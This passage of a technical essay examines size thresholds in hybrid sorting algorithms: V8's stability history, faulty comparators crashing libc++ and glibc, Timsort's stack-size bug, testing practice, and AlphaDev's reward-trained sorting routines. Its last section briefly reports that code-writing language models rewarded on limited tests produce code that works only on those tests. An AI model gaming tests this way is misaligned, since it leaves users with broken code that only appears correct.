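The libc++ fix came with a test that uses McIlroy's comparator to build a hostile list of 1,048,576 numbers, sorts the list and checks the result. The test runs the heapsort code and guards against losing it. At the rate measured before the fix, the old code would have taken more than four minutes to sort that list. A reviewer of the 2017 patch had asked for a similar benchmark, because without one the next person to speed up `std::sort` might undo the improvement without noticing. OpenBSD keeps McIlroy's program among its regression tests for `qsort`.

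## When both sides of a cutoff give the same answer, and when they do not

Callers usually don't know which side of a cutoff their input falls on. This is harmless if both sides give a correct answer, but there may be more than one correct answer. V8's *Stable Array.prototype.sort* uses the example of seven dogs in alphabetical order, three rated 12, two rated 13 and two rated 14. If the sort only has to put the ratings in descending order, 3! × 2! × 2! = 24 outputs are correct, and insertion sort and quicksort may return different ones. If the sort also has to be stable, only one of the 24 is correct.

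The two sides of a cutoff are equivalent under a contract if, for every input the contract allows, both return a result it permits. The threshold then affects only speed, and a maintainer can move it without making any answer wrong. If the contract also limits running time, the threshold can't grow freely with the length of the list. Most disputes about real cutoffs are about which results the contract permits for ties, or whether it allows faulty comparators.

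### Stable below the threshold and unstable above it

V8 got its first cutoff on 30 September 2008, when *Faster sort* (olehougaard, 2008) added insertion sort for arrays of up to 22 elements to speed up short sorts. Longer arrays still used quicksort, which is unstable. The JavaScript standard allowed this, and even its seventh edition, quoted in Microsoft's *2.1.48 [ECMA-262/7] Section 22.1.3.25 Array.prototype.sort (comparefn)*, described the sort as "not necessarily stable".

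At first the short arrays were not stable either. Chromium's code for *Faster sort* finds the place for each new element by binary search, stops as soon as it meets an equal element, and inserts the new one in front of it. Two equal elements therefore come out swapped. A plain backward scan, which V8 adopted in 2010, moves each element only past larger ones and so leaves ties alone. Working through both versions by hand on the seven dogs gives this:

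| Rating | Original order | Binary insertion, 2008 | Backward scan, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Choco, Ghost | Ghost, Choco | Choco, Ghost |
| 13 | Bandit, Falco | Falco, Bandit | Bandit, Falco |
| 12 | Abby, Daisy, Elmo | Elmo, Daisy, Abby | Abby, Daisy, Elmo |

V8's sort still used the binary search on 7 April 2010, when V8's developers reviewed antonm's change *Early specialize sorting functions depending if there is a custom comparator* (2010). One reviewer, Lasse Reichstein, called the search "overkill" because the sort has to read and write every element after the insertion point anyway. He suggested finding the place and shifting the elements in one backward pass. The author agreed and promised to test a cleaned-up version on "perfbots", Chromium's automatic speed tests. The backward scan was already in place by the time of a later change, Chromium's *Do not preconvert to string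 as it apparently has minimal performance benefit*.

The new scan also affected two sort-stability tests in WebKit, the browser engine that Chrome used at the time. Chromium's file of expected test results recorded V8's sort as unstable, with no plans to change it. On 15 April 2010, muhin (2010), in *[v8] mark Array.prototype.sort tests which verify if sorting is stable as passing* reported that the algorithm for arrays of up to 22 elements had changed and was now stable, and that the two tests should be marked as passing. The limit of 22 was the same as in 2008.

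A reviewer, David Levin, found it confusing that a comment saying V8's sort was not stable appeared just above two stability tests that passed. He proposed a new comment, added the same day, to explain that the tests "only happen to pass" because of the algorithm V8 uses for small arrays, and that they would fail on larger ones.

The exchange between Reichstein and antonm doesn't show that anyone changed the sort to pass these tests. Reichstein's reason for the backward scan was to avoid unnecessary work, and neither of them mentioned stability or WebKit. Antonm may well be the person who reported the change to WebKit, but that wouldn't establish a motive. The developers also didn't present the passing tests as evidence that V8's sort was stable.

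Around the end of 2010, Chromium's *Version 3.0.4* lowered the limit from 22 to 10 and introduced a new rule for choosing pivots. Sorting an array of 15 elements could reorder equal ones before April 2010, could not for about the next eight months, and now could again. Ten elements that all compare equal come back in their original order, but eleven come back in the order 6, 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, because the code that picks the pivot moves three elements before partitioning starts. The comment above the function still gave the limit as 22 until Chromium's *Fix comment of quicksort bailout parameter on array.js* corrected it about six years later.

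All of these versions met the standard, but together they misled many people. According to V8's account, developers would test their code on a short array, see a stable result, and then get an unstable one in production when the array was slightly longer. Other engines had the same problem at different lengths. Mathias Bynens lists Chakra, Microsoft's engine, as using stable insertion sort for up to 512 elements and quicksort above that, so even a test with several hundred elements would have shown a stable sort.

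In August 2018, *Move Array.p.sort to Torque and use TimSort instead of QuickSort* (Zünd, 2018) replaced V8's quicksort with Timsort, which is stable at every length. The change took three attempts because the first version broke some ChromeOS tests and the second was also reverted. V8's team also proposed making stability part of the standard, and ECMAScript 2019 was the first edition to guarantee it (Exploring JS, *Array.prototype.sort()*). The old code was correct when it was written, but it would now be faulty for arrays of more than ten elements with ties.

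### Strict weak ordering

A C++ comparator returns true if its first argument must come before its second. The standard requires it to be a strict weak ordering, which *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* breaks down into four conditions. Two elements tie if neither must come before the other.

| Condition | What it requires | A comparator that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreflexivity | No element comes before itself | "a is less than or equal to b" |
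| Asymmetry | If a comes before b, b does not come before a | The same one, when a and b are equal |
| Transitivity | If a comes before b and b before c, a comes before c | Rock, paper, scissors |
| Transitivity of ties | If a ties with b and b with c, a ties with c | "a is smaller than b by more than 1" |

With the last comparator, 1 ties with 1.8 and 1.8 ties with 2.6, but 1 comes before 2.6. The comparator looks like a reasonable way to ignore small differences, so a programmer could easily write it without noticing that it allows no consistent order.

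The base case and the general path of a hybrid sort skip different comparisons and checks, so a faulty comparator can do serious harm on one side of the threshold and no visible harm on the other.

### Thirty elements work and thirty-one may crash

If a comparator uses `<=` where the contract requires `<`, insertion sort moves each element past its equals as well as past larger elements, and the bounds check stops it at the front of the list. Ties come out reversed, but this isn't visible in a list of plain integers. When Kutenin wrote about libc++, its sort used insertion sort for up to 30 elements of simple types such as integers, and for up to 6 elements of other types, so it would sort 30 integers correctly even with `<=`.

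On 31 integers the sort starts by partitioning. One of its loops scans from left to right for an element that does not come before the pivot:

```
while comp(A[i], pivot):
    i = i + 1
```

The loop has no bounds check because, with a valid comparator, the pivot or an element equal to it will stop the scan. With `<=`, an equal element doesn't stop it. If the piece contains nothing larger than the pivot, the scan continues past the end of the list into the memory after it, and may crash the program. Kutenin reports that users at Google had tested such comparators on small ranges, where everything worked. He adds that an attacker who can make the list longer could use the fault to crash the program.

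The comparator was wrong at every length, but a test could reveal the bug only with a list of more than 30 elements. A test suite with lists of 5, 10 and 30 elements might look thorough to the comparator's author, who has no reason to know that libc++ switches algorithms at 31.

### NaN and the errors that short lists hide

A caller can break the contract without writing a comparator. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0/0, and x < NaN and NaN < x are both false for every x. NaN therefore ties with both 1 and 2, but they don't tie with each other, so ties are no longer transitive. According to Kutenin, calling `std::sort` on a list of floating-point numbers that contains a NaN is formally undefined behaviour, meaning the C++ standard places no limits on what the program may do.

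He expected that, in practice, the worst result in libc++ at that time would be a badly ordered list, not a crash, but he gave no proof. For fewer than 7 elements, libc++ used insertion sort, and he found that nobody can construct a case that fails `std::is_sorted`, which checks whether a list is in order.

`std::is_sorted` checks only that no element comes before its left neighbour. Insertion sort moves each new element left for as long as it comes before its left neighbour. When it stops, it doesn't come before the element on its left. It does come before the element on its right, if there is one, so by asymmetry that element can't come before it. Every pair of neighbours therefore passes the check, even if the comparator isn't transitive, as in rock, paper, scissors.

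But a list can pass the check without being in order. Insertion sort leaves the list 2, NaN, 1 unchanged because NaN < 2 and 1 < NaN are both false. `std::is_sorted` accepts the result for the same reason, even though 2 comes before 1. The check fails only when two adjacent elements are in the wrong order. A quicksort can cause this on longer lists because it infers the order of two elements from their comparisons with a pivot. If the pivot is NaN, 2 and 1 both tie with it, and the sort may leave them side by side in the wrong order without ever comparing them.

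A better check for this case would remove the NaNs from the output and test whether the remaining numbers are in order. It would reject 2, NaN, 1. If a program has to sort such data, its comparator can put all NaNs after all numbers, which restores a strict weak ordering.

### A faulty comparator in the GNU C library

A comparator for the C library's `qsort` returns a number whose sign gives the order, as in JavaScript. Many programmers write it as a subtraction, a − b, which is wrong for 32-bit integers that are far apart. Subtracting 2,000,000,000 from −2,000,000,000 gives −4,000,000,000, which doesn't fit into 32 bits and usually wraps round to 294,967,296. The comparator then ranks −2,000,000,000 before 0, 0 before 2,000,000,000, and 2,000,000,000 before −2,000,000,000. The subtraction never overflows for values within a billion of zero, so a test that uses only such values won't reveal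 the mistake.

Qualys' security advisory *Out-of-bounds read & write in the glibc's qsort()* (2024) describes what the GNU C library did with such a comparator. Up to version 2.38, its `qsort` normally used merge sort and switched to quicksort when it couldn't get the memory for merging. Qualys repeatedly ran a test program with the faulty comparator, and nothing happened. When the researchers made the sort use quicksort, the program almost immediately began overwriting memory outside the array.

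The fault was in the fallback's base case, a final pass of unguarded insertion sort. A comparator that isn't transitive can rank another element before the sentinel at the front, and the loop then runs past the start of the array, reading and overwriting the memory there. Qualys traced the missing bounds check back to at least 1992.

The library's developers had already found the problem while rewriting `qsort` and had added the bounds check. The check keeps the sort inside the array, but it can't produce a sorted array from an inconsistent comparator. In January 2024 they returned to merge sort, this time using as the fallback the same heapsort that Chiu found failed to sort arrays of two elements.

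In this case the branch depended on available memory instead of length, but it affected testing in a similar way to libc++'s threshold. Qualys hadn't looked for vulnerable real programs, but was certain that some existed, because calls to `qsort` and comparators of this kind are both common.

### Whose fault it is

The GNU C library's security team, in a statement that Qualys reproduces, placed the responsibility with the caller. The C and POSIX standards leave the behaviour of `qsort` undefined if the comparator is not transitive, so in the team's view any entry in the public register of vulnerabilities should be filed against the programs that pass such comparators, though it acknowledged a "quality of implementation issue". Debian's advisory, as published by LinuxSecurity, also doesn't count the fault as a vulnerability in the library, but announces that Debian has hardened `qsort` against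 callers that misuse it.

Vincent Lefevre argued the other side in a message that Poyarekar (2024) quotes. He reasoned that if the problem wasn't obvious even to the library's developers, less experienced programmers would make the same mistake. He therefore thought the library should handle such comparators by returning the elements in some indeterminate order or by stopping with an error message.

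In C++ terms, this is a disagreement about whether a function's contract should be narrow, leaving behaviour undefined for some inputs, or wide, defining an outcome for every input. Bergdoll (2023), in *Safety vs Performance*, tested what 20 sorts in C, C++ and Rust do when the comparator is not a strict weak ordering. Six of the seven Rust sorts returned the original elements in an unspecified order or reported an error, and the seventh could duplicate some elements and lose others. Only three of the 13 C and C++ sorts were safe, and Bergdoll couldn't tell whether that was by design or by accident.

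Duplicating elements can be as dangerous as reading outside the array. If the elements are pointers to memory blocks that the program must release exactly once, a duplicate makes it release the same block twice, and a block whose pointer was lost is never released.

The usual argument for a narrow contract is speed, since bounds checks take time. Bergdoll found no correlation between speed and safety across the sorts he tested. He wrote ipnsort, one of the safe ones, and disclosed that interest. His comparison shows that a fast sort can be safe, but it covers whole libraries that differ in many ways, so it can't show that bounds checks take no time in any particular one.

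If a comparator is inconsistent, no order is correct, so there is a strong case for blaming the caller for the order of the output. That case doesn't extend to lost elements or out-of-bounds access, because a sort can avoid both whatever the comparator returns. A narrow contract also leaves callers to find their own mistakes, which is harder when the base case below a cutoff tolerates comparators that the general path doesn't.

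V8's developers protected both sides of the cutoff to some extent, although a comment in their code noted that the JavaScript standard allowed arbitrary behaviour for inconsistent comparators. The quicksort never compared the pivot with itself, so a comparator that ranked an element differently from itself couldn't cause endless recursion. V8's test suite also checks that sorting with an inconsistent comparator terminates and keeps all the elements. But that test sorts only three elements, so with a cutoff of 22 or 10 it would have run only the insertion sort.

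Sometimes the base case is more fragile than the code above the cutoff. A comparator may raise an exception and end the sort early. Suppose plain insertion sort is sorting 2, 3, 1. It lifts out the 1 and shifts the 3 to the right, which leaves 2, 3, 3 in the list. If the next comparison raises an exception, the 1 is lost. A partitioning loop that only swaps elements would have kept all three. In Bergdoll's test, six of the seven Rust sorts guaranteed that the list would keep its elements after an exception, but none of the 11 C++ sorts did. A sort with a wide contract has to preserve the elements after an exception on both sides of its cutoff.

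### Hyrum's law

Even a caller with a valid comparator may rely on behaviour that the contract doesn't promise. Hyrum Wright observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the contract says (Hyrum's law). For an unstable sort, the order of tied elements is one such behaviour.

Before replacing the algorithm behind `std::sort`, Google's engineers shuffled the input to each sort in a test build. They found a couple of thousand tests that depended on the order in which sorting and selection functions left equal elements. Fixing them all took about a year.

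Many were golden tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy and fail if anything differs. Such a failure doesn't show whether the new output is wrong or only different. Kutenin's example is a database query that sorts rows by one column. PostgreSQL and MySQL return the tied rows in different orders, and both are correct. A golden test based on one database's output would fail on the other's.

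The dependence can also cause trouble in running systems. If two services sort the same data and compare checksums, the checksums may not match when only one service has the new algorithm. Kutenin warns that this could cause errors for users and even lost data. In a couple of places, Google had to keep the old sort available while teams moved over.

Some teams switched to `std::stable_sort`, which keeps tied elements in their original order but took 10 to 15 per cent longer in Google's benchmarks and needs extra memory proportional to the length of the list. Others investigated the failures and found a different problem in their code. The project turned up several hundred bugs in all.

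Hyrum's law describes what users do, but it doesn't determine who is responsible for the consequences. If maintainers had to preserve every observable behaviour, they could never change a threshold in an unstable sort, because raising it from 16 to 20 can change the order of equal elements in a list of 18. However, the V8 case shows that a whole community of users can misread a contract when they see better behaviour on short arrays than it guarantees. The remedy in that case was to change the contract.

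When Firefox sorts an array with a comparator, it uses insertion sort below a certain length and merge sort above it. Both are stable, so a valid comparator gives the same list either way, but the threshold changes how often the sort calls the comparator. At 16 elements, insertion sort calls it far more often than merge sort does, and code on a page can detect the difference by counting or logging the calls. When the developers rewrote the sort, jandem kept the old limits, under 24 elements for ordinary arrays and under 8 for typed arrays, so that the number of calls would not change (*Reevaluate Array/TypedArray insertion sort threshold*). jandem later proposed measuring again and using one limit for both.

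## How maintainers check a cutoff: proof, exhaustive tests and review

A proof can show that the code on both sides of a cutoff returns correct results for lists of every length, but only measurements can show whether the threshold is good. Maintainers mostly rely on tests and code review, but both have missed faults in size-specific code, sometimes for years.

### A proof that works for almost any threshold

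Peter Lammich's *Efficient Verified Implementation of Introsort and Pdqsort* (2020) describes versions of both sorts with proofs checked by a program called Isabelle. He followed the code of the GNU C++ library and of Boost, a widely used collection of C++ libraries. He proved that both routines always finish, leave the same elements in sorted order, and change nothing outside the range being sorted. The proof covers the code down to the form from which the LLVM compiler generates machine code. It assumes the comparator is a valid ordering, so it does not cover the faulty comparators described in the previous section.

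The proof gives each part of the sort a small contract of its own. These are the main ones for pdqsort:

| Part | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | A bounds check, or no element in the piece smaller than the one just before it | A sorted piece |
| Pivot selection | More than four elements | Another element no greater than the pivot, and another no smaller |
| Partitioning | A pivot selected in this way | Smaller elements on the left, larger ones on the right |
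| Heapsort | Nothing further | A sorted piece |

The threshold is only a named constant in this proof. Insertion sort and the general path both produce a sorted piece, so the proof works whichever of them handles a piece of 20 elements. The only restriction is that the threshold must be at least 5, because pivot selection needs more than four elements. The proof would still hold with a threshold of one million, although the sort would then take quadratic time on lists of up to a million elements.

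The correctness proof doesn't depend on the depth limit either. It holds for any starting value of the counter, because every partition leaves smaller pieces, so the sort must eventually finish. A version with no heapsort fallback would satisfy the same theorem. Lammich left the proof of the O(n log n) bound for later work. He also mentions that his sort replaced a simple quicksort that had caused a stack overflow in another verification project.

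Lammich timed his sorts against the originals on 23 kinds of list, using 100 million integers or 10 million strings, on a laptop and a server. The running times differed by less than 20 per cent, except for pdqsort on already sorted integers on the laptop, a difference he could not explain. His versions were often faster. For the integer tests he switched off Boost's branch-avoiding partitioning, which he had not verified, so the results don't show how his code compares with Boost's fastest version. Verifying introsort took about 100 hours, and pdqsort took another 30.

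### Java's table of stack sizes

Timsort uses a stack to store the lengths of the runs it has not yet merged. Java's version sets the stack's size before it starts, using a short table keyed on array length. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) reports that Python used a fixed size of 85, which a comment in the Java code describes as "too expensive".

| Array length | Places on the stack |
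|---|---|
| Under 120 | 5 |
| 120 to 1,541 | 10 |
| 1,542 to 119,150 | 19, later 24 |
| 119,151 or more | 40, later 49 |

Merging was meant to keep each run on the stack longer than the next two combined, and the table relies on this. Every run except the newest also has at least 16 elements. By a slightly cautious count, five waiting runs must therefore have at least 1, 16, 17, 34 and 52 elements, starting from the newest. These add up to 120, so a shorter array can never have five runs waiting, and five places are enough. The same calculation gives 1,542 elements for ten runs and 119,151 for nineteen.

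The code did not always maintain the rule, because it checked only the top three runs. Suppose the stack holds runs of 120, 80, 25 and 20 elements, and a run of 30 arrives. Timsort merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then stops, because 80 is more than 45 + 30. But the rule is still broken further down, because 120 is less than 80 + 45. When the rule fails, runs can be shorter than the table allows for, so more of them fit into an array.

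Stijn de Gouw and Frank de Boer recount that their group found the fault while trying to prove Java's sort correct with KeY, a verification tool for Java, and reported it in February 2015. Once they had written the rule down precisely, they saw within an afternoon that the code broke it. They then constructed arrays that make the stack as deep as possible. At 65,536 elements, such an array needs 21 places. Java originally provided 19, which its developers had already raised to 24 after an earlier bug report. At 67,108,864 elements, the worst array needs 41 places, but the table provided only 40, so the sort crashed with an out-of-bounds error. CWI, the Dutch research institute where the group was based, described the earlier fix as wrong.

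Ordinary tests had almost no chance of finding this overflow. On a random array of 67,108,864 elements, Timsort produces runs of 16 and merges them in equal pairs, so the stack holds about 23 runs at most. Only an array whose runs have particular lengths in a particular order fills all 40 places. The sort returns correct results until the stack overflows, so a test that checks the output gives no warning.

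The group proposed checking the top four runs instead of three, and used KeY to prove that the stack then never overflows. The proof took more than two million steps, about 5,000 of which needed human input. It left out the two long methods that do the merging, so it doesn't show that the output is sorted. In benchmarks on three machines, the extra check changed the average speed by less than 0.3 per cent.

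Python adopted the new check, although its larger stack could overflow only on lists of more than 2^49 elements. Such a list's pointers alone would take up over 4,000 terabytes. Ali (2015) reported the same fault in the D language's standard library. Java's developers kept the old merging rule and raised the stack length from 40 to 49, the largest number in the group's worst-case analysis.

But a stack of 49 places was also too small. The analysis assumed that the rule could not fail for two neighbouring runs, and Auger and colleagues found that it could. Runs of 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27 elements, in that order, leave 109, 83, 56, 28 and 27 on the stack, where 109 is less than 83 + 56 and 83 is less than 56 + 28. Auger and colleagues built an array that needs 50 places and crashes the sort. They also proved that 86 places are always enough for arrays of fewer than 2^31 elements,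 one more than the 85 that Java's developers had considered too many, but they recommended adopting Python's fix.

The original paper gave only a hand-written proof of Timsort's false assumption, while the fix that Java turned down had a machine-checked proof. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues (2017) found another false claim in Java's library, in the comments of its sort for arrays of numbers, but proved that the code is correct. Timsort's false assumption did harm because the stack sizes depended on it.

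### Checking every length

Some size-specific code has so few possible inputs that a program can try them all. This works for small sorting networks because of the 0-1 principle. It also works for the minimum run lengths that CPython's Timsort has used since 2025, because they depend only on the length of the list.

The design notes for CPython include a program that computes the runs for every list length up to 2 million and checks that the number of runs is a power of two and that every merge is as balanced as the scheme should make it. The argument for that balance covers lists of any length, so the program mainly guards against mistakes in translating it into integer arithmetic.

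An exhaustive check covers only inputs up to its size limit. Java's 40-entry stack overflowed only on arrays of more than 60 million elements, and only for certain orders of those elements.

At a sort's real threshold, the general path has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, but the threshold is an ordinary constant, so a test build can lower it. With a threshold of 5, lists of eight elements go through partitioning, and 545,835 lists cover every order of eight elements, including ties. If the code on both sides of the cutoff is correct, the sort must pass at this threshold too. This test would find errors in the partitioning loops and in the switch to the base case, but it would miss errors in code that runs only on long lists. For example, the older libc++ sort chose pivots from five elements instead of three in pieces of more than 1,000.

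### Testing lengths around the threshold

More often, a test suite tries only some lengths. These should include the lengths just below, at and just above each threshold, because an off-by-one error in the condition may affect only one of them. For the older libc++ sort, with its fixed-size routines, two insertion sort limits and pivot rule, the lengths to test are 5, 6, 7, 30, 31, 1,000 and 1,001. Callers should also test their comparators on longer lists, because a faulty comparator could crash this sort at 31 elements but not at 30.

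Tests that use a fixed selection of lengths become outdated when a maintainer moves the cutoff. *Replace quickSort with pdqsort for performance and robustness*, a change to the Dart language's `collection` package, raised the cutoff for insertion sort from fewer than 24 elements to fewer than 32. A test with lists of 23, 24 and 25 elements would have covered both sides of the old cutoff, but now it would run only insertion sort. The change added benchmarks but no tests. Testing every length from zero to a few hundred avoids this problem and takes very little time.

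Tests can check more than the order of the output. Bergdoll, whose study of faulty comparators appears in the previous section, also tried comparators that modify the elements they compare, such as by incrementing a counter stored in each. Insertion sort holds an element in temporary memory while it finds the right place, so a comparator may update that copy, and the sort must write the updated copy back. He also ran the Rust sorts under Miri, a tool that executes a program step by step and reports memory operations that Rust's rules forbid. Two of the seven failed under one proposed set of pointer rules and passed under another, and Rust's developers have not yet decided which rules to adopt.

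### Shuffling lists in debug builds

Google's engineers shuffled each list before sorting it, which exposed tests that depended on the order of equal elements, and they contributed the shuffling to libc++'s debug mode.

The shuffle takes its random seed from the memory address of a variable, as *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* explains. Many operating systems choose new addresses each time a program starts, so the order of tied elements can change between runs, and a test that depends on that order fails some of the time. To find the sort responsible, the engineers replaced calls to `std::sort` with `std::stable_sort` one by one until the test passed.

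Shuffling exposes faults in the code that calls the sort, but it can hide faults in the sort itself. With shuffling on, the sort almost never receives a list that is already in order, or a saved list designed to cause bad partitions. Tests that use such lists need a build without shuffling.

The engineers also checked comparators in the test build. Checking every group of three elements takes time proportional to n³, so they checked only up to 20 elements per call. Because the list is shuffled first, those 20 are a random sample. If a list of 1,000 numbers contains one NaN, the sample includes it in only 2 per cent of calls, but a test suite that sorts many such lists will probably find it.

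### What reviewers ask for

In April 2015 Orson Peters proposed pdqsort for the GNU C++ library, in the email thread Peters (2015), *pdqsort - a faster std::sort*. Jonathan Wakely, one of the library's developers, replied that he would be "nervous about switching to a novel algorithm" instead of one that had held up over time. Peters answered that the code was only 300 lines long, including comments, and that as far as he knew only three of its techniques were new. He considered them easy to prove safe.

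Another developer, Christopher Jefferson, was willing to merge it if it worked for elements that a program can move but not copy, and if Peters ran it against the library's existing test suite. Jefferson also wanted benchmarks on deques and on strings with long identical beginnings, which are slow to compare. A threshold chosen for integers may be wrong for either, because the relative speed of comparing and moving elements is different. The thread doesn't record a decision, but in 2020 Lammich still described the library's sort as introsort.

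Dart did switch to pdqsort, and its developers kept a copy of the old code so that benchmarks could compare the two versions. The benchmarks use six kinds of list, normally with 50,000 elements, all containing only integers. The change also replaced binary insertion sort with plain insertion sort as the base case. For 31 random elements, plain insertion makes about 260 comparisons on average and binary insertion about 114. Every comparison in this package calls a function supplied by the caller, so if that function is slow, the new base case could make the sort slower, and integer benchmarks would not show it.

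One of the six lists is called "pathological", which its comment describes as a worst case for naive quicksort. It holds the even numbers in ascending order, then the odd numbers in descending order. The new code samples nine of the list's 50,000 elements and picks 12,501 as its first pivot. That puts a quarter of the elements on the smaller side, which the code counts as a good partition. The list was not designed against the new pivot rule, so the benchmark may never reach the heapsort fallback. Dart's version also leaves out the swaps that pdqsort normally makes after a bad partition, so only the fallback protects it from lists that keep causing bad partitions. Benchmarking a list generated with McIlroy's comparator, like the one in libc++'s test, would show how well the fallback works.

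Speed benchmarks also don't measure how much larger a change makes the programs that use it. The benchmarks for libc++'s heapsort fallback measured only time, and the first report that the fallback had made Chrome larger came six months after the merge.

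## Size-specific code from reward-trained systems: AlphaDev and language models

In 2022 libc++ adopted sorting routines for three, four and five elements from AlphaDev, DeepMind's reinforcement-learning system. AlphaDev's reward was based on testing those routines on every possible order of their elements. Language models that write code are usually rewarded for passing a limited set of tests, and some of the code they produce works on few inputs outside those tests.

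### The assembly game

Mankowitz and colleagues turned writing a short program into a single-player game. The program starts empty, and each move adds one processor instruction to the end. The player sees the program so far and the register and memory values it produces on a fixed set of inputs. The game ends after a limited number of moves, and the player wins if the program is correct and fast.

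AlphaDev chooses its moves the same way as AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for chess and Go. A neural network rates the possible next instructions and predicts how the game will end, and a tree search uses those ratings to look ahead. The network then trains on these games. Training took at most two days, and AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs.

For comparison, Mankowitz and colleagues ran a search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements. Starting from scratch, it examined up to 31 trillion programs without finding the best ones. When it started from a good sorting network, it matched AlphaDev on three, four and five elements with less computation. Reinforcement learning was therefore not the only way to find these routines.

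### Checking correctness on every order

The reward has one part for correctness and one for speed. To score correctness, the training system runs the program on test inputs and compares the results with the sorted lists. For up to five elements, the tests cover every order, including ties, which makes 541 tests for five elements. The finished routines only copy and compare elements, so one that passes all 541 tests will sort any five numbers, and a program can't pass them all by special-casing the tests.

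Six elements have 4,683 possible orders, enough to slow training considerably, and seven have 47,293. For six to eight elements, Mankowitz and colleagues therefore tested programs only on lists of 0s and 1s, of which there are at most 256. To ensure that the 0-1 principle applied, they restricted conditional moves with a rule they proved sufficient. If the last comparison on a test list found two equal values, a conditional move was legal only if its source and destination both held that value. The restriction may rule out some good programs, but AlphaDev still beat the human benchmarks by three instructions for six elements, two for seven and one for eight.

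The faulty 26-instruction program for four elements, described earlier, shows why the restriction mattered. Correct programs of this kind need at least 28 instructions, so a reward that favoured short programs and tested only lists of 0s and 1s would have ranked the faulty program above every correct one.

AlphaDev also wrote a decoder for VarInt, a number format in Google's Protocol Buffers that stores seven bits of a number in each byte and uses the eighth to show whether another byte follows. A decoder of up to five bytes has billions of possible inputs, and the correctness reward was based on tests of only 80, chosen to cover common uses. Its decoder was about three times as fast as the human benchmark. But a decoder that mishandled some four-byte numbers outside the 80 would have earned the same correctness reward. Mankowitz and colleagues report no such fault, though ruling it out would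 take a check beyond the reward.

### Measuring speed on a sample

The speed part of the reward either penalises each extra instruction or uses measured running time. Penalising program length works well for routines without branches. Among correct programs for three to seven elements, the correlation between program length and running time was between 0.98 and 1.00. For routines that accept any input length up to a maximum, the correlation was 0.65 for up to three elements, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, so in the last case longer programs tended to be faster. In a separate programming-contest problem, AlphaDev's 29-instruction program took 12 per cent less time than the 13-instruction human one because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

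For variable lengths, Mankowitz and colleagues therefore measured running time. For each measurement, they ran a program on 10,000 random inputs. They took 1,000 measurements across several machines and used the fifth percentile, assuming that interference almost always makes a program slower. Timing every candidate would have taken too long, so a second output of the neural network predicted running time, and the system measured less than 0.002 per cent of the programs.

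Unlike correctness, speed therefore depended on which inputs and machines were used. A program that was fast on random integers but slow on nearly sorted input would still have scored well.

### Routines for a fixed length and for any length up to five

These are the shortest programs AlphaDev found, measured in instructions:

| Elements | AlphaDev | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 17 | 18 |
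| Exactly 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 | 63 | 115 |

For five elements, libc++ received a 43-instruction version because that version translated into more efficient C++. The three-element routine saves an instruction because, once B and C are in order, the smallest of A, B and C is the smaller of A and B.

The routines that handle every length up to a maximum branch on the length. The human benchmark checks the length and jumps to the sorting network for that length. AlphaDev's routine for up to four elements sorts a list of two directly. For a longer list, it sorts the first three elements and then, if there is a fourth, uses a simplified routine to put it in place. When AlphaDev was trained on measured time, its routines took 4 to 6 per cent less time than the benchmarks.

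A tester can check these branches completely, because lists of one to five elements have 1 + 3 + 13 + 75 + 541 = 633 possible orders, including ties. The code is only required to sort up to five elements, so there is no general path that the tests could miss. In libc++, human-written code sorts longer lists.

### The 70 per cent and the 1.7 per cent

Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new routines made libc++'s sort up to 70 per cent faster on five elements and about 1.7 per cent faster on more than 250,000. On five elements, the supplement shows that sorting took 59 to 79 per cent less time, depending on the processor and the type of number. The changes for 262,144 elements, the longest lists they timed, varied much more:

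| Change in sorting time | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integers | −0.97% | −1.69% | Not significant |
| 64-bit integers | −1.27% | −0.48% | −2.78% |
| Floating-point numbers | +1.22% | −1.55% | −0.80% |

The 1.7 per cent is the result for 32-bit integers on ARM. On Intel, floating-point sorting became slightly slower, and was already 2 per cent slower at 16 elements, even though the five-element routine took 71 per cent less time. So a large gain in a small routine timed by itself did not guarantee a gain in the sort that calls it.

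The 70 per cent also includes the benefit of removing branches, which the old libc++ routines used and the new ones don't. Any ordinary sorting network would have given that benefit. In *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, Kutenin doubts that removing one instruction would show up in a benchmark. The near-perfect correlation between length and speed doesn't resolve that doubt, because it came from programs that differed by up to several instructions.

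Neri tested the doubt more directly by timing AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine for three numbers against plain C++ code for the three compare-and-swaps of the usual network, which recent compilers turn into 18 instructions. After he subtracted the time spent reading the test cases, AlphaDev's routine took 6 to 29 per cent longer, depending on the processor and the compiler. These are small benchmarks on a few machines, but they show that the shorter routine isn't always faster.

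Neri also disputed the claim by Mankowitz and colleagues, based on a search of more than three days, that no program for sorting three elements has fewer than 17 instructions. Besides his branchless routine of 15 instructions, he gave one of 14 with a loop. The branchless routine compares all three pairs, packs the results into a number, and uses that number to look up each element's sorted position in a small table. Ullrich and Hack's later search confirmed that the claim does hold for programs made only of moves, comparisons and conditional moves.

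The benefit inside a quicksort depends on the data. Aly and colleagues found that routines for three to five elements sped up quicksort negligibly on random arrays. Sorting networks for three to eight elements made quicksort about 1.25 times as fast on 10,000 random elements, and the gain shrank on longer arrays.

### The routines in libc++ since 2022

The LLVM review page describes the new functions as generated by reinforcement learning and meant for integers. A reviewer asked for tests on elements not adjacent in memory and on non-numeric types. The new versions run only for simple types, so a test suite that sorted only ordinary integer arrays would no longer have run the old routines. In January 2022 another reviewer, O'Dwyer (2022), played down poor benchmark results for four elements. He assumed that nobody much cares how fast `std::sort` is on arrays that short, and that losing some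 speed there to sort large arrays faster was a good trade.

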